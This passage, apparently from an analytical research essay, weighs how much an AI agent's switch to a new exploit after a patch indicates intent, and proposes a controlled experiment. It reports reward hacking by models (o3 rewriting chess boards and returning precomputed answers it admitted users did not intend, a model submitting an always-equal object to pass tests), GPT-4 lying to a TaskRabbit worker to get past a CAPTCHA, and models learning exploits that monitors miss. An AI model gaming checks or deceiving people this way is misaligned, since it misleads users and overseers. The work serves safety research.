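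This position has no obvious defender in print. The closest is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by a group at the UK AI Security Institute. They compare research on AI "scheming," the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but nobody had estimated how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. He also proposed that apes produced long strings of signs because they had learned to keep signing more or less at random until food or tickling arrived. Summerfield and colleagues liken this behavior to reward hacking.

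Summerfield and colleagues find similar gaps in the research on AI. In one study, models played chess against a powerful program, and the researchers counted attempts to tamper with the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as hacking. But the study's definition also covered merely unexpected moves, which could have been bad moves.

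Dharna and colleagues also discuss what may be the best-known story of a model getting past a block. During a safety evaluation, GPT-4 encountered a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle meant to keep automated programs out of a website. It got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve the puzzle, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. However, a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser. Dharna and colleagues add that the lie was the model's own choice. The story therefore gives some evidence about deception, but very little about whether the model would have looked for a way around the block by itself.

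Summerfield and colleagues say they take the risk seriously, and they do not claim that such behavior never involves intent. They ask for control conditions and a clearly stated null hypothesis, the ordinary explanation that a study has to rule out. They argue that perfect behavior is a poor null hypothesis because models make random errors even without bad intent. For exploit substitution, "the agent never switches" would also be a poor null hypothesis, because agents can switch without intent.

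The position fails because it applies one baseline to every kind of switch. A ratio of 1.3 for switches during training doesn't imply the same ratio for an agent that changes its method within minutes. The criticism of anecdotes also applies to the older cases, because they don't give a rate.

### Whether knowledge makes the older cases irrelevant

The opposite position is that we can learn nothing about language models from evolved creatures, because a language model can know what its users want. The best argument for this is in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, points out that the boat-racing agent in CoastRunners did not know how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was exploiting anything.

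The situation is different with o3. Asked to write a fast program, it planned to find the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and return that. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. o3 still planned an exploit in most runs, including 14 of the 20 in which the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. People who took METR's tests for money had a similar incentive, but METR knows of only one who cheated in this way, though it adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

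METR makes this argument about exploits in general and doesn't claim that the older cases are irrelevant to a switch. When it discusses training, it relies on something like plain search itself. If developers penalize every exploit that a monitor catches, METR expects models to learn exploits that the monitor misses, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high reward. That explanation doesn't depend on the model knowing what the user wants.

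The knowledge is also uneven. On some tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were what the user intended. And a model may learn an exploit before it learns that the exploit is wrong. Beigi and colleagues give an example from the training of their programming model on a sorting problem:

- At step 20, the model sorted the list honestly.
- At step 40, it submitted an object that counts as equal to anything, and thought this was correct.
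- At step 80, it submitted the same kind of object but was unsure whether it counted.
- At step 140, it wrote that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests, and submitted it.

At step 140 the model was cheating knowingly, but this knowledge can't explain where the exploit came from, since the model was already using it 100 steps earlier. Someone who saw only step 140 couldn't tell this. This is one example, and with other exploits the knowledge may have come first, since the model's scores for explaining hacks generally rose before hacking became frequent.

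An observer does best to treat what an agent knows as evidence separate from the switch. Suppose the observer starts at 40 percent instead of 10 because of o3's answers about its plan. A training-time switch, with its ratio of 1.3, then raises the figure to 47 percent. Almost all of the added suspicion comes from o3's answers.

### Asking how the agent switched

A more modest position is that the older cases change the question from whether an agent switched to how it switched. Researchers in model forensics already work this way, although they developed their methods for alarming behavior in general. For the least clear cases, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests collecting many runs, instead of studying one closely, and checking whether the behavior varies with difficulty, oversight and the agent's stake in the outcome. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) draws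 hypotheses and ways of measuring from criminological theories to study when and why models cheat, but does not claim that machines are offenders.

The details of a switch can have much higher likelihood ratios than the bare fact that it happened. Suppose the second exploit uses a file that the agent could have learned about only from the patch. Perhaps 30 percent of switches by agents that seek exploits would have this feature, but only 3 percent of switches from habit, which gives the detail a ratio of 10. Multiplying by 1.5 for the switch itself gives 15, which raises the observer's probability that the agent seeks exploits from 10 percent to about 63 percent. These numbers are also invented, but they show why an investigator might learn more from one odd detail than from several further switches.

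An agent that switches exploits might do so partly from habit and partly because it saw a way around the task. *Why did my model do that* reports a similar case, in which disclosure in Kimi K2.5's email to investors fell to about 3 percent only after the researchers removed several possible motives together. They recommend combining unrelated methods because they usually have no way to check the true cause.

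The main objection to this approach is practical, because investigators must reproduce an incident before they can vary it, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says success is far from certain. They need at least the full record of messages and copies of the files, and the agent may also have used live services that have since changed. A capable misaligned model would probably act where it could plausibly deny bad intent. Its switches would then look like habit, and even careful questions about how they happened might not distinguish habit from bad intent.

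Some people would accept weaker evidence of scheming because overlooking a scheming model could be disastrous. Summerfield and colleagues object that judging evidence by the stakes encourages groupthink and damages the field's credibility. But a company can keep the stakes out of its estimate and still act on a small probability. If strong protection costs 1 unit and leaving a subverting model unprotected costs 20, protection is worthwhile whenever the probability of subversion is above 5 percent. A company that puts the probability at 10 percent should already have protection in place, so a switch of exploits that raised its estimate to 13 percent would not change the decision.

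### When the search is partly inside the agent

Trained habit may be harder to rule out than the table suggests. Programming agents constantly run into missing libraries and failed commands, and those that try something else finish more tasks, so training will tend to favor them. The same habit can lead to an honest method or to an exploit. If it produced a switch 55 percent of the time instead of 40, the likelihood ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.1.

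METR may have seen a habit of this kind in a programming-contest task. Agents often assumed that the answers to the problems were available and wrote code to read them, though none were. METR counted this as reward hacking because the agents might have learned it from exploits in training. It also notes that a model isn't rewarded for its score on these evaluations, so cheating on them is evidence of what the model learned earlier.

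Such a habit can include search. After an error, an agent might list several options, estimate which will pass the tests and choose the most promising. This does within one run what Krcah's breeding program did over many generations. If an agent preferred exploits to honest routes that were equally easy and equally likely to work, that would be better evidence that it seeks exploits than the switch itself.

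Training can also make an agent less likely to switch. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* describes Boat Race, a small grid game in which an agent is supposed to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrow tiles. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained on the points, learned to step back and forth on a single tile so quickly that they never tried a full lap. In another of the paper's games, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. GPT-5-mini, which had no training on Boat Race, fell into the same back-and-forth loop and continued even after noting it in its reasoning. If a designer blocked that tile, models like these might be slow to find another exploit or the intended route.

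### Failures to switch that nobody reports

The calculation assumes that the observer chose a run before knowing whether the agent switched. Usually, the observer hears about a run because somebody noticed a switch and reported it. Suppose an agent switches by blind luck in 5 percent of runs, and researchers do 100 runs and publicize any switch they see. They will have at least one to report 99 percent of the time, and virtually every time if the agent seeks exploits. The ratio is then about 1, so an observer who hears only that an agent switched should stay at 10 percent, not move to 57. With ten runs, the ratio would be about 2.5, and the observer should move to 22 percent.

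Researchers can add to the problem by looking for exploits mainly in high-scoring runs. On a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, METR first examined runs with unusually high scores. Where it found exploits, it read every run of the same task and found far more attempts, because many had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. On a patched task, an agent that tries the blocked exploit and gives up will get a low score, while an agent that finds a working replacement will get a high one. A search that starts from high scores will therefore miss more of the failures than of the switches. If 40 of 100 blocked agents switched, and researchers noticed 80 percent of the switches but only 10 percent of the failures, the apparent rate of switching would be 84 percent.

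This bias affects both sides of the comparison. The older anecdotes favor surprising results, and UK AISI notes a common criticism that researchers in the newer work find alarming behavior by deliberately looking for it. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so comparing the two sets of stories can't show whether language models switch more often. To show that, researchers would need to publish how many agents were blocked and how many of those switched.

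### An experiment to measure the baseline

A direct comparison would give different kinds of system the same task, exploits and patches. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* comes closest among existing studies. It gives language models simple games that researchers had designed for reinforcement-learning agents, and it keeps a hidden score for what the designer wanted. It does not patch the exploits and watch for replacements. A suitable environment would have at least three known exploits and an honest solution, and would be new, so that the language model could not have read about it. Four systems would try it:

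- Random search would try sequences of actions and keep none of them.
- An evolutionary algorithm would copy and vary the sequences that scored best.
- A reinforcement-learning agent would start with an untrained network.
- A language model would make repeated attempts, in some runs remembering its earlier failures and in others starting afresh each time.

Researchers would first run every system many times without patches to learn how easily each one reaches each solution, since this may differ between systems. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned to play Minecraft after imitating videos of people playing. A glitch let an agent make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, and the reward counted this as success. An agent that had imitated a wide range of play learned to use the glitch. Another, which had imitated only the first few minutes of games, did not, perhaps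 because it had a stronger habit of crafting things properly. Such a difference in whether agents use an exploit or solve the task honestly doesn't require intent.

The researchers would then block the most common exploit and record how many trials each system takes to find its next solution, counted the same way for every system, and whether that solution is an exploit or the honest one. Suppose that, before the patch, a language model reached the remaining exploits twice as often as the honest solution. If ease were all that mattered, about 67 percent of its fresh runs after the patch should end in an exploit. With 200 runs, random variation would usually leave the share between 60 and 73 percent, so a result of 80 percent would need another explanation.

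Some runs should block an honest method instead of an exploit. If the language model finds another route just as quickly in those runs, its speed after a patch reflects a general tendency to reroute. These runs would also provide a measurement to replace the invented 0.4 in the table. The language model should play both with and without a clear statement of the goal. In Boat Race, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from about −9 to 22, out of a maximum of roughly 45, so part of its poor performance came from not knowing what the designer wanted.

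The chance that an agent seeking exploits will switch is harder to measure, because researchers need an agent whose motive they already know. They could instruct a copy of the language model to look for ways around the task. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests a similar way to test forensic methods, using two models that take the same bad action, one from a bad motive and the other by mistake. An agent told to cheat may not switch as often as one that cheats unprompted, so this estimate would be less certain than the others.

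The results would also apply only to similar tasks. METR found that o3 used an exploit in 0.7 percent of runs on one collection of tasks and was more than 43 times as likely to do so on RE-Bench, where it could usually see the whole scoring function. Rates of switching could vary as widely, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison in several environments before using the results to judge an agent elsewhere.
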